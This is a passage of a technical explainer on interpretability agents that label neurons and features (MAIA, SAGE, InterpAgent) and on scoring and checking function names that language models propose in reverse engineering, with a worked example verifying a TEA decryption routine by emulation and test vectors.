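MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes MAIA's work on one neuron. MAIA first used `dataset_exemplars`, which returned images of people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. It then listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible causes of the neuron's activation. A one-pass labeller would have had to choose one of these or use a label like "people in formal wear".

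MAIA instead edited images to test each hypothesis separately. An experiment of this kind might look like this (the code follows MAIA's format, but the prompts are invented):

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    prompts = ["a close-up portrait of a man in an open collar"] * 3
    edits = ["replace the open collar with a bow tie",
             "make the man smile",
             "cover the man's chin with a thick beard"]
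    images, titles = tools.edit_images(prompts, edits)
    activations, masked = system.neuron(images)
    notes = tools.describe_images(masked, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, masked, titles, notes)
```

Each edit changes one thing, so a large change in activation points to a cause. The results might be as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Edit | Activation before | Activation after |
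|---|---|---|
| Bow tie | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| Smile | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Beard over the chin | 2.0 | 1.9 |

In MAIA's actual experiment, adding a bow tie to a human face increased the neuron's response, but this left open whether the response depended on the face. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe a further test, in which MAIA generated a bow tie on a pet and another on a child. High activations on both would rule out "formally dressed men". A long tie would be worth trying too, since testing only bow ties can't establish whether "bow ties" or "neckwear" is the better label. If the long tie had little effect, the agent could finish with the label "bow ties".

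MAIA changes only the images and never the neuron's own value, so its label covers only what the neuron responds to.

### How MAIA's labels compared with human ones

Rott Shaham and colleagues first tested MAIA on 85 synthetic neurons, following the approach of *FIND*. Each neuron combines two existing image tools that find a named object and outline it, so the researchers know exactly what the neuron responds to. Some neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

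"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" compared MAIA with MILAN, an earlier model that captions a fixed set of top-activating images, and with eight interpretability researchers, who used MAIA's tools and instructions on a quarter of the neurons. Paid judges saw the correct answer next to two descriptions and picked the closer one. They preferred MAIA to MILAN 73% of the time, MAIA to the researchers 53% of the time, and the researchers to MILAN 83% of the time.

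Synthetic neurons are probably easier to label than real ones, because each has a short correct label. Real neurons may detect edges, or a wheel-and-spoke pattern found in both flowers and bicycle tyres, and the tools used to build synthetic neurons can't reproduce either.

The team tested labels for real neurons by checking whether they predicted activations on new images. It sampled 100 units from each of three image networks, ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. Each neuron had three labels, so its pool contained 42 prompts. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts in the pool that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least, and DALL-E 3 generated the images. Pooling the prompts penalises incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its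 label mentions only trains, a dog picture from another method's prompts may be among the supposedly unrelated images and activate the neuron strongly.

In a separate test, people read a description and tried to pick the set of strongly activating photos from four sets. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows both results. The activations are averages over images that should activate the neuron, so they can be compared only within a row.

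| Test and network | MILAN | MAIA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| Activation, DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| Activation, CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Correct choices, ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| Correct choices, DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| Correct choices, CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |

MAIA beat MILAN in every comparison. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe MAIA's labels as often on a par with those of experts, which fits the activation results for DINO and CLIP. But people found the experts' labels more useful than MAIA's on all three networks, by almost 14 percentage points on DINO.

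The averages also combine very different results from different layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, images chosen to fit MAIA's labels had an average activation of 7.10, against 1.74 for unrelated images. In the first block, the figures were 0.78 and 0.69, so the labels were almost no help in predicting activation. The researchers' own labels did no better there, with figures of 0.46 and 0.64. Perhaps many of these early neurons have no good short description.

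MILAN was also a fairly weak baseline. CLIP-Dissect, another older method that runs no experiments, scored close to MAIA on ResNet-152 (3.37) and CLIP (3.36), but far below it on DINO (0.44).

The team also tried the labels in a practical task. The network they used classified four breeds of dog and had learned to rely on the backgrounds, because each breed mostly appeared in one setting in the training images. MAIA examined 50 neurons and picked out 22 that seemed to respond to a single breed whatever the background. When the backgrounds changed, a new classifier that used only those neurons was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 78.6% for a classifier using 23 neurons chosen from MILAN's captions. This is encouraging, because MAIA could test whether a neuron depended on the background by showing it the same breed on a beach and in snow.

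### Where MAIA went wrong

MAIA's image tools didn't always follow instructions. Instruct-Pix2Pix sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, and Stable Diffusion had trouble with requests like "a flagpole without a flag". If the agent asks for a portrait without a bow tie and gets one with a bow tie, it may wrongly conclude that bow ties don't affect the component. Its documentation therefore includes an instruction to replace things instead of removing them. Results generally improved when DALL-E 3 replaced Stable Diffusion, but DALL-E 3 also generated the test images, which may have inflated that version's results.

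Confirmation bias is harder to fix. MAIA sometimes generated an image that produced a higher activation than any photo in the dataset, then stopped and wrote a label for that image alone. In one case it generated a single underwater scene and gave an overly specific description without trying anything else.

The prompt may encourage this by telling the agent to update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than those from earlier experiments. But a low activation can be the most informative result, particularly on an image that should score high under the hypothesis. Anyone adapting the prompt should consider dropping that instruction and asking the agent to try at least once to disprove its leading hypothesis.

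GPT-4V is an old model, so current models may make some of these mistakes less often. Weaker models did much worse in 2024. Gemini 1.0 Pro, given an image of a dog, reported a cat that nobody had generated, with an invented activation of 14.21. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by comparing the numbers in a description with the code's recorded output.

### SAGE: testing several explanations of a feature

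Later agents applied the same approach to language models, where an experiment is simpler because the agent can write a test sentence without an image generator. SAGE, from late 2025, labels sparse autoencoder features and divides the work among four roles. The paper's experiments used GPT-5 for all four.

In SAGE, an explainer reads the ten top passages and proposes four explanations, including at least one about what should *not* activate the feature. A designer writes test sentences, the software measures the activations, and an analyzer marks each explanation as "accept", "reject", "refine" or "refute". Despite its name, "refute" means that SAGE keeps the explanation and tries a different sentence. A reviewer then looks for gaps in the evidence and can ask for more tests, up to three rounds. If several explanations remain, the final label includes all of them.

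For a feature in Gemma-2-2b, another small model, the one-pass description was about "multithreading synchronization", which is how programmers keep parallel tasks from interfering with each other. SAGE confirmed that the feature was active on locking code in Python, C++ and Java. It also tried "He turned the lock on the door", which did not activate the feature, and added to the label that the feature does not respond to locks of this kind.

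Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method, using GPT-5 and the same top passages for both. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, 67% of new sentences written from SAGE's labels activated the feature strongly, compared with 12% for Neuronpedia's. SAGE did better on this measure in all twelve layers they tested across three models. Its labels improved predictions of activations on existing text much less, and in one layer they were no better.

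SAGE accepts explanations based on whether sentences written from them activate the feature, so it isn't surprising that it does best on a measure of the same thing. The sample was also small, with ten features from each layer. Even SAGE's labels often failed in some layers of Qwen3-4b, where as few as 23% of the new sentences activated the feature.

More precise labels are also longer. SAGE's label for the "can't" feature covers spelling, punctuation, line breaks and "occasional spillover". That is useful to someone checking the feature, but someone scanning a list of 500 would probably want a short label with the details underneath.

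### InterpAgent: finding the feature first

With MAIA and SAGE, someone has to choose which component to label. InterpAgent, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), can instead start from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text".

One part of it, FeatureFinder, runs Spanish and other prompts through the model and records every feature's activation on each. It keeps features that are reliably and substantially more active on the Spanish prompts, then uses a language model to screen these candidates. For French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese together, the statistical filter produced 2,453 candidates, and the language model kept 18.

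The other part, FeatureExplainer, labels the chosen feature. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, then revises the best ones based on where they did badly. For one feature in a Gemma-2 model, the one-pass label described expressing knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting, but didn't mention that the text was in French. After revision, the top label was "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts". For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" scored almost equally well, so InterpAgent flagged the feature as having more than one meaning and reported the competing labels.

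These cases are better evidence than the headline result. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often a revised label ranked above the one-pass label:

| Model writing the labels | Features | Revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |

But each one-pass label competed against up to four revised ones. With four revised labels, one of them would come first 80% of the time by chance if all five labels were equally good. The results for Claude and Gemini are close to 80%, and GPT-4o mini's one-pass labels did better than chance.

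InterpAgent can also change a feature's activation, which MAIA's labelling procedure can't do. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando amplified a feature labelled as Spanish or Hispanic language and culture, the model's continuation of "Hello, my name is" changed from Michael, a student at the University of Iowa, to Carlos, who was going to study at the University of Costa Rica. This supports a claim about how the feature affects the output, as well as what activates it. But the test is optional, and by default it doesn't affect how labels are ranked.

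Labelling features by experiment costs more than labelling them from examples, but the sums are small. With GPT-4o mini, one-pass labelling took one model call, 7 seconds and $0.0002 per feature, while InterpAgent took 13 calls, 176 seconds and $0.0061. Labelling 16,000 features with the agent would cost about $98 and take a month if it handled them one at a time, though many copies could work in parallel. By the paper's estimate, the same job would cost nearer $2,000 with GPT-5.4. It would be sensible to use one-pass labelling for every feature and save the agent for those that someone intends to rely on.

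### Neurons or features

SAGE and InterpAgent mainly label features, because researchers came to see individual neurons as responding to too many unrelated things to name. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early evidence. He blames weak tools and ordinary design problems that overloaded the later layers. Cammarata finds that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret when the network has later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In a companion paper on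 language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used agents to write neuron descriptions and concluded that neurons are "concisely describable".

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron may still need more than one label, because it may contribute different concepts in different contexts.

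In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for safety tasks, based on each neuron's top-activating passages, automated description and outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

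The argument isn't settled. The Information called Cammarata's work controversial in a headline, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-standing focus on breaking whole networks into components to work that can help with safety sooner.

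The choice between labeling neurons and labeling features affects how long a label stays useful. A neuron is part of the network, so its layer and number identify it for as long as the weights stay the same, much as an address identifies a function in a binary. A feature's number identifies it only within the autoencoder that produced it, so the old labels don't carry over if someone trains a new autoencoder on the same network.

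### The two practices side by side

The table compares a typical model connected to IDA or Ghidra through a protocol bridge with the interpretability agents described here.

| Step | Model in a disassembler | Interpretability agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the target | A function, by address or placeholder name | A neuron or feature, by layer and number |
| Reads first | Pseudocode | Top-activating images or passages |
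| Gathers more evidence | Reads callers, called functions and strings | Creates new inputs and measures activations |
| Intervenes | Rarely, though some bridges include a debugger | Changes the inputs; InterpAgent can also change the feature's value |
| Stops | When it has worked through the requested functions | When a hypothesis survives its tests or the budget runs out |
| Writes | Names, types and comments | A description, or several, and often a short label |
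| Stores the result | In the analysis database, next to the code | In a log, a results file or a site such as Neuronpedia |

The disassembler model reads the code but usually doesn't test its conclusion. With a debugger, it could run `sub_401a20` on 256 bytes that all have the value 1. The result would be 0, which supports the claim that the function keeps only the lowest eight bits of the sum. The interpretability agent does test its conclusion, but it usually doesn't examine the mechanism. If it looked at a neuron's output weights before writing its label, it might notice a word like "John" that the top passages don't reveal.

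A function's name appears in the code of every function that calls it, which helps in naming those functions too. A neuron's label, however, is stored outside the network, so an agent working on another neuron sees it only if someone includes it in the prompt.

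## Testing a function name or comment

Most published accuracy figures come from comparing proposed names with the originals in a program's source code. In most practical work, the analyst has only a stripped binary and has to test the name against what the code does.

### Scoring a name against the original

Suppose that `sub_403300` decrypts one block of data with TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm. Its programmer called it `tea_decrypt_block`, and a model proposes `decrypt_data`.

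Exact match gives this proposal a score of zero because the two names differ. That test is strict even for people. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026) cites a study in which two developers independently chose the same name for a function only 6.9% of the time.

Word overlap gives partial credit. The usual version, token F1, splits each name into words and compares the two sets, here {tea, decrypt, block} and {decrypt, data}. Precision is the share of the proposed words that appear in the original, and recall is the share of the original's words that appear in the proposal. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

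```
precision = 1/2
recall    = 1/3
F1        = 2 × (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4
```

A score of 0.4 looks like a mostly wrong answer, but `decrypt_data` is true. It is just vague, since it leaves out the cipher and the fact that the function handles one block at a time. Other proposals show how little the score has to do with truth:

| Proposed name | Precision | Recall | F1 | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
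| `decrypt_data` | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 | Yes, but vague |
| `decipher_tea` | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 | Yes, and specific |
| `tea_encrypt_block` | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | No, wrong direction |
| `xtea_decrypt_block` | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | No, wrong cipher |

Both false names ranked above both true ones. An analyst who believed `tea_encrypt_block` would look for the readable data in the function's input instead of its output, whereas `decrypt_data` would only leave the analyst with more to work out.

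Won and colleagues count synonyms as matches, using CodeWordNet, a resource that links words programmers use interchangeably. If it links "decipher" to "decrypt", the F1 score of `decipher_tea` rises to 0.8, but `tea_encrypt_block` stays at 0.67. The score also depends on which words are counted. In the *REBENCH* example, the original name is `extract_trim_name` and the proposed name is `get_file_name`. Won and colleagues accept "get" for "extract" and get an F1 of 0.8, but they leave out the wrong word "file". Counting it would lower precision from 1 to 2/3 and F1 to 0.67.

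Embedding similarity uses a model to turn each name into a list of numbers, then measures how close the lists are. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar lists, which helps the measure match "decipher" with "decrypt". But "encrypt" and "decrypt" also occur in similar contexts, so a name with the opposite meaning can still score well. According to *SoK*, only 6% of the systems that generate names, summaries or pseudocode report embedding similarity, while 44% report F1.

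Comments are harder to score by overlap because there are more ways to phrase them. BLEU-4, a measure from machine translation, is normally zero if two texts share no run of four words. "Adds up the bytes of a buffer and keeps the lowest eight bits" and "Computes an 8-bit checksum over the input" would score zero against each other, though both describe `sub_401a20` correctly. *SoK* reports zero scores for real summaries that preserve the meaning.

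A person or a model can judge the meaning directly, but judges disagree too. *R3-Bench* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had three language models compare two sets of labels for variables and structure fields. Agreement between the models was 0.857 on which set covered more of the code, but only 0.587 on which was more precise. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) didn't tell its model judge whether the run being graded had succeeded, and compared the judge's verdicts with a human expert's. Both precautions are sensible, and for names the first would mean hiding who or what proposed each one.

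Some benchmarks let the model propose several names. *REFORGE* asks for three in ranked order and reports both the first name's score and the best score of the three. If the third suggestion for `sub_403300` were `tea_decrypt_block`, the best-of-three score would be 1.0. The best-of-three score is an upper limit on how much the suggestions help an analyst, who has to choose among them without an answer key.

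### Results on functions and variables

For *REBENCH*, one of the larger tests of naming, Won and colleagues compiled open-source C and C++ programs for four types of processor, at optimisation levels from O0 (none) to O3 (aggressive). They then tested seven open models of 13 to 15 billion parameters on 40,000 functions. The table gives the best model's F1 in each setting, counting synonyms as correct.

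| Processor | Function names, O0 | Function names, O3 | Variable names, O0 | Variable names, O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x64 | 0.156 | 0.162 | 0.207 | 0.065 |
| x86 | 0.377 | 0.382 | 0.094 | 0.102 |
| ARM | 0.107 | 0.126 | 0.236 | 0.141 |
| MIPS | 0.060 | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.079 |

These scores are low, even allowing for the metric's faults. The models were small, and Won and colleagues compressed them to run faster, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current hosted model would perform. The comparisons between settings are more informative. x86 and x64 are closely related, so the large gap between their function-name scores probably reflects which functions were in each sample as well as the models' ability. On 500 functions from the firmware of small connected devices, function-name scores were close to zero. One of the names missing from the training data was `HAL_delay`, which any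 firmware developer would recognise.

Variables and structure fields have their own benchmarks. *ReSym* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained one model for local variables and another for structures. Yu and colleagues later built a larger dataset with more accesses to structure fields. They found that general-purpose models did poorly without similar solved examples to imitate. With them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the original text of 51.6% of the expressions in ReSym's test set, but only 35.0% in a 5,000-function sample of the new data.

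A much simpler method, which counts which names tend to occur near which short sequences of code, averaged 40% across names and types on that sample, compared with 36% for the best language model. Newer models may have changed the ranking, but the result shows that a good score on this task doesn't require much understanding of the program.

*Reveree* tested more recent models as agents, on a task closer to an analyst's. Benkraouda and colleagues gave nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, each with a hidden string to recover. They scored the work in stages, with separate credit for recognising an algorithm (for example, by spotting a loop that combines data with a constant) and for naming it. On hard puzzles, the agents mapped the binary's structure but then got stuck on what the code meant. Few of these runs succeeded with more time or reasoning effort,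 and larger, newer or more expensive models weren't reliably better. So if a model can't explain a function, giving it more time to think may only produce a more elaborate guess.

### Optimisation, obfuscation and familiar code

Many studies report that compiler optimisation makes functions harder to name, but part of this effect comes from how they measure it. *REFORGE* compiled 15 purpose-written programs and asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to name the functions. It could evaluate 220 functions without optimisation but only 132 at the highest level, because the compiler had merged, inlined or removed the rest. Averages at the two levels therefore cover different sets of functions. When the study compared each surviving function with its own unoptimised version, the models' mean F1 changed by between −0.006 and +0.033, with no solid evidence of a decline.

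The *REBENCH* scores fit this finding for function names, which were slightly easier to recover at O3 on all four processors. But the best score for variable names on x64 dropped by about two thirds, probably because the optimiser keeps values in registers, reuses the registers and removes intermediate steps, so the decompiler's variables no longer match the programmer's. An analyst therefore has more reason to doubt the variable names in an optimised binary than the function names. Names of functions with inlined code also need care, because they may describe only the outer function.

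Scores on ordinary open-source programs are a poor guide to how a model will do on protected malware, because obfuscation deliberately removes evidence of what the code does. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* tested models on code disguised before, during and after compilation, and found that reasoning ability and domain expertise accounted for much of the difference in their performance.

Overlap with training data can greatly inflate scores. AsmDepictor, which *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) describes as translating assembly instructions into names, reached an F1 of 0.715 on its own data. According to Won and colleagues, it scored only 0.05 in a comparison on the data for SymGen, a competing system by Jiang, Jin and Lin that scored 0.351. ReSym's model fell from 56% on its own test set to 8% on R3-Bench. Yu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that their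 data is harder, but a model that had learned patterns specific to one collection of programs would show the same drop.

*SoK* explains that programs share libraries and copied functions, so a random split can put nearly the same function in both the training and the test data. The packages coreutils and OpenSSL make up about a third of the software mentions in the studies it surveyed. The source code of both has been public for decades, so a general-purpose model has very likely been trained on it.

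A model that remembers OpenSSL is useful when an analyst's target contains OpenSSL, but a score earned from that memory doesn't show how well the model handles the vendor's own code. Benkraouda and colleagues tested for memory by giving models a puzzle's description without the binary. The models reproduced answers from one public collection, picoCTF, but showed almost no recall of another, NYU-CTF. When the researchers renamed or reworded the puzzles, the agents still solved most of those they had solved before, so they were also doing real analysis. Vals AI avoids the problem by writing its own 19 test programs, which average about 17,000 lines each.

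### Checking a name without the source

An analyst can start by splitting the name into claims. `tea_decrypt_block` makes three: the cipher is TEA, the function decrypts, and it handles one block at a time. Some of these may be true and others false, so each needs its own evidence. Here is the function, in simplified pseudocode:

```c
void sub_403300(unsigned int *a1, unsigned int *a2)
{
  unsigned int v2 = a1[0], v3 = a1[1];
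  unsigned int v4 = 0xC6EF3720;
  for ( int i = 0; i < 32; ++i )
  {
    v3 -= ((v2 << 4) + a2[2]) ^ (v2 + v4) ^ ((v2 >> 5) + a2[3]);
    v2 -= ((v3 << 4) + a2[0]) ^ (v3 + v4) ^ ((v3 >> 5) + a2[1]);
    v4 += 0x61C88647;
  }
  a1[0] = v2;
  a1[1] = v3;
}
```

Constants and strings are the quickest things to check. TEA's well-known constant, `0x9E3779B9`, doesn't appear here, but two values derived from it do. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding `0x61C88647` is the same as subtracting the constant, and the starting value `0xC6EF3720` is 32 times the constant with the overflow cut off. A text search for the constant would have missed both. The starting value also supports "decrypt", because encryption starts this running total at zero and counts up.

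The constant doesn't prove that the cipher is TEA, because its successor XTEA, the RC5 and RC6 ciphers, and several hash functions also use it. If a model names the function from the constant alone, the name is a guess.

The next step is to check the function's callers. Suppose one of them steps through a buffer eight bytes at a time, passes the same 16-byte array as `a2` on every call, and then uses the buffer as a web address. That fits a block cipher decrypting stored settings and rules out a hash function. It doesn't distinguish TEA from XTEA, since both use eight-byte blocks and 16-byte keys.

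Looking at neighbouring functions also helps systems that name functions. In *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026), the agent names each function from its own code and short summaries of the functions it calls directly. These can't show how callers use the function's result, so checking the callers adds evidence the agent didn't have.

### Telling TEA from XTEA

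TEA uses the same key words in the same places in every round, as `sub_403300` does with `a2[0]` to `a2[3]`. XTEA uses part of the running total to choose a key word, so its pseudocode would normally contain `a2[v4 & 3]` and `a2[(v4 >> 11) & 3]`. An experienced analyst could tell the two ciphers apart by reading the code. But if the compiler unrolls the loop, it can work out every value of `v4` in advance and replace those expressions with fixed positions, which makes the difference much harder to see.

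A test vector, which is a published input with its correct output, works either way. For a key of 16 zero bytes, the vectors are:

| Cipher | Encrypted block | Decrypted block |
|---|---|---|
| TEA | `41EA3A0A 94BAA940` | `00000000 00000000` |
| XTEA | `DEE9D4D8 F7131ED9` | `00000000 00000000` |

The analyst can run the function by itself in an emulator, which imitates the processor in software:

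1. Load the binary into the emulator, then reserve eight bytes for the block and 16 zero bytes for the key.
2. Write the TEA block into memory as two 32-bit numbers. In x86 byte order, the first number becomes `0A 3A EA 41`.
3. Pass the two addresses as `a1` and `a2`, start at address 403300 and stop when the function returns.
4. Read the eight bytes back, then repeat with the XTEA block.

If the TEA block turns into zeros and the XTEA block doesn't, the cipher is TEA. The odds of 64 bits matching by accident are negligible. The same run confirms that the function decrypts and that it processes one block.

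If neither block works, the name may still be close. The analyst may have the byte order wrong, or the program's author may have changed the number of rounds or the constant, which malware authors sometimes do to defeat automatic detection. If the structure supports it, a name like `tea_variant_decrypt` would be safer. An all-zero key can't reveal whether the function reads the key words in an unusual order, so it is worth running a second test with four different key words and comparing the result with a trusted TEA implementation.

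Decrypting something that the program itself encrypted is a weaker test, because getting the original data back shows only that the two functions undo each other. A pair of XTEA functions would also do that.

### Functions with no published answer

Most functions have no test vector, but the analyst can write a few lines of code that do what the name describes, then run that code and the original function on the same inputs. The inputs have to produce different outputs for each likely explanation. For `checksum8`, the bytes 1 and 1 work because adding them gives 2 and exclusive-or gives 0. The bytes 1 and 2 would not help, since both operations give 3. Empty buffers, very large values and negative numbers are also worth including because many wrong descriptions hold for ordinary inputs.

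*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a function that checks five signed integers in turn and returns the position of the first one that isn't greater than zero. The decompiler in angr produced a neat version but treated the integers as unsigned, which turns −1 into a large positive number. Ghidra's version was less neat but correct. A model reading angr's version could reasonably comment "returns the position of the first zero". That comment would match the pseudocode but be wrong about the program, and running the function once with −1 would expose the mistake.

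For the same reason, the test should run the original machine code rather than a recompiled copy of the pseudocode. Liu and colleagues had language models repair the output of five decompilers until it compiled. Even with the best pairing of decompiler and model, only 22.3% of the recompiled programs fully or partly matched the behaviour of the originals, and 1.2% printed exactly the same output.

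`sub_403300` could pass every TEA test and still behave differently if it checked a setting elsewhere in memory. The analyst would notice that branch by reading the code. Running the code can in turn correct a misreading. Some functions are hard to check by either method because they depend on a server's reply or on hardware that the analyst doesn't have. No run can confirm a name like `hide_from_antivirus`, because it describes the programmer's intention. The analyst can rename such a function after the action it performs, for example `delete_log_file`.

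Emulating one function may take minutes, or hours if the function needs a lot of surrounding state. In a large program, an analyst would emulate only the functions that many others call, those that the conclusions depend on, and a sample of the rest.

### When to keep the placeholder

A wrong name is usually worse than a placeholder like `sub_403300`. The placeholder shows that nobody has identified the function, and a later pass over all the names that start with `sub_` will find it. A wrong name leaves the function out of that pass and misleads anyone reading the code that calls it.

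If a wrong name does *c* times as much harm as a correct one does good, renaming a function is worthwhile when the probability of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). When *c* is 4, for example, the model should be more than 80% sure. The threshold is higher for a function with 200 callers than for one with a single caller.

A less specific name is often better than a guess or a placeholder. If the only evidence is the constant and the callers, `decrypt_block` is well supported, but `tea_decrypt_block` would be a guess. The uncertain part can go in a comment, such as "TEA or XTEA; no test vector run". If the model can't tell even what kind of operation the function performs, it should keep the placeholder and comment only on what is visible, such as constants and buffer sizes.

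There is little direct evidence on how often models guess when they should keep a placeholder. Scores such as token F1 and exact match give zero to both a missing name and a completely wrong one, so guessing can only raise a model's score. A model may also fill gaps from hints in the prompt, as Talos found with malware. Hu and colleagues list hallucination and weak grounding in the machine code among the regular failings of language models in reverse engineering.

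Asking a model the same question several times can expose some guesses. If five new conversations produce `tea_decrypt`, `xtea_decrypt`, `rc5_round`, `tea_decrypt` and `hash_block`, the evidence in the prompt doesn't settle the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because a model can repeat the same mistake. ReSym uses a more elaborate version of this idea, combining the answers to many queries and checking them against each other with logical rules.

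The prompt should at least let the model decline to name a function. An analyst could tell the model to name a function only if it can point to a constant, string, call or test result that supports each word of the name, and otherwise to keep the placeholder name and list possible names. The model may still invent a justification, but the analyst can then check a specific claim, such as whether `0x9E3779B9` rules out XTEA.

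## Testing a label on a network component

A component has no original name to check its label against, so researchers test whether the label helps someone predict the component's activations or its effect on the network's output. A label that does well on one kind of test can do badly on another.

| Test | Procedure | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A model reads the label and predicts the activation on each token | The label fits where the component is active, and how strongly |
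| Detection | A model reads the label and sorts passages into active and inactive | The label fits the right kinds of passage |
| Fuzzing | A model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit the label | The label fits the right words |
| Generation | A model writes new passages from the label, and the network runs on them | New text that fits the label activates the component |
| Intervention | The tester changes the component and compares the outputs | The label fits what the component does to the output |

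### Predicting activations from a label

Take the feature with the label "statistics from a sports match". In simulation, a model sees the label and a passage but not the activations, and predicts a value for each token. For "finished with 27 points", it should predict a high value on "27" and values near zero elsewhere. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*, over all the tokens in the test:

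```
r = Σ(a − mean a)(s − mean s) / √( Σ(a − mean a)² · Σ(s − mean s)² )
```

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Halving every prediction leaves *r* unchanged, so the score depends on the pattern of activation but not on its absolute size.

Simulation is expensive because the model has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced detection and fuzzing as cheaper alternatives that need only a yes or no for each passage. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the saving from detection and open models at about 150 times. A common score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

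```
balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active examples accepted
                         + share of inactive examples rejected)
```

Guessing gives 0.5. Other studies report the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random active example above a random inactive one. Guessing also gives an AUC of 0.5.

Running both tests can show what is wrong with a label. The label "numbers" would do well on fuzzing for the sports feature, because the marked words in active passages are numbers. It would do worse on detection, because a model using that label would also accept "27 million in sales".

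Generation tests the label on new text, written after the label. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), a model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The label passes if the feature's mean activation is higher on the first five. *SAEExplainer* (2026) still uses this test. It is easy to pass, since any difference is enough, and it can't expose a label that is too narrow. "Points scored in basketball" would pass for the sports feature, because none of the test sentences would be about football. MAIA's evaluation reduced this problem by pooling the prompts written for several competing labels.

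### Good scores, bad labels

The best-known challenge to these scores is *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang and colleagues. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They used GPT-3.5 to write sentences containing words that fitted each label. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated each neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fitted the label.

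The neurons were active on 64% of the words that fitted their labels (precision 0.64), and half of the words that activated them didn't fit the labels (recall 0.50). One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The mean F1 score was 0.56. Among these top labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so a higher simulation score was no reason to trust a label more.

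The cause was the choice of test passages. OpenAI had scored each label on five passages with very high activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". All five top passages contain "2000", so the mistake can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance that at least one of the five random passages will is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label would therefore almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong.

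Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the output as their labels implied. They explain the method with a hypothetical example. Suppose that a model continues "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The tester runs it on "The year after 2000 is", records a neuron's activation, and inserts that value while the model processes the 2023 sentence. If the neuron carries the year, then:

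```
output(2023 sentence, with the neuron's value from the 2000 sentence)
    = output(2000 sentence) = "2001"
```

The team tested labels about numbers, verbs, times and places with tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as changing random neurons, though the labels did somewhat better on numbers. Changing neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had far more effect on every task. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. A task may depend on hundreds of neurons, so finding no effect from changing one doesn't prove that its label is wrong.

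### Which scores catch a bad label

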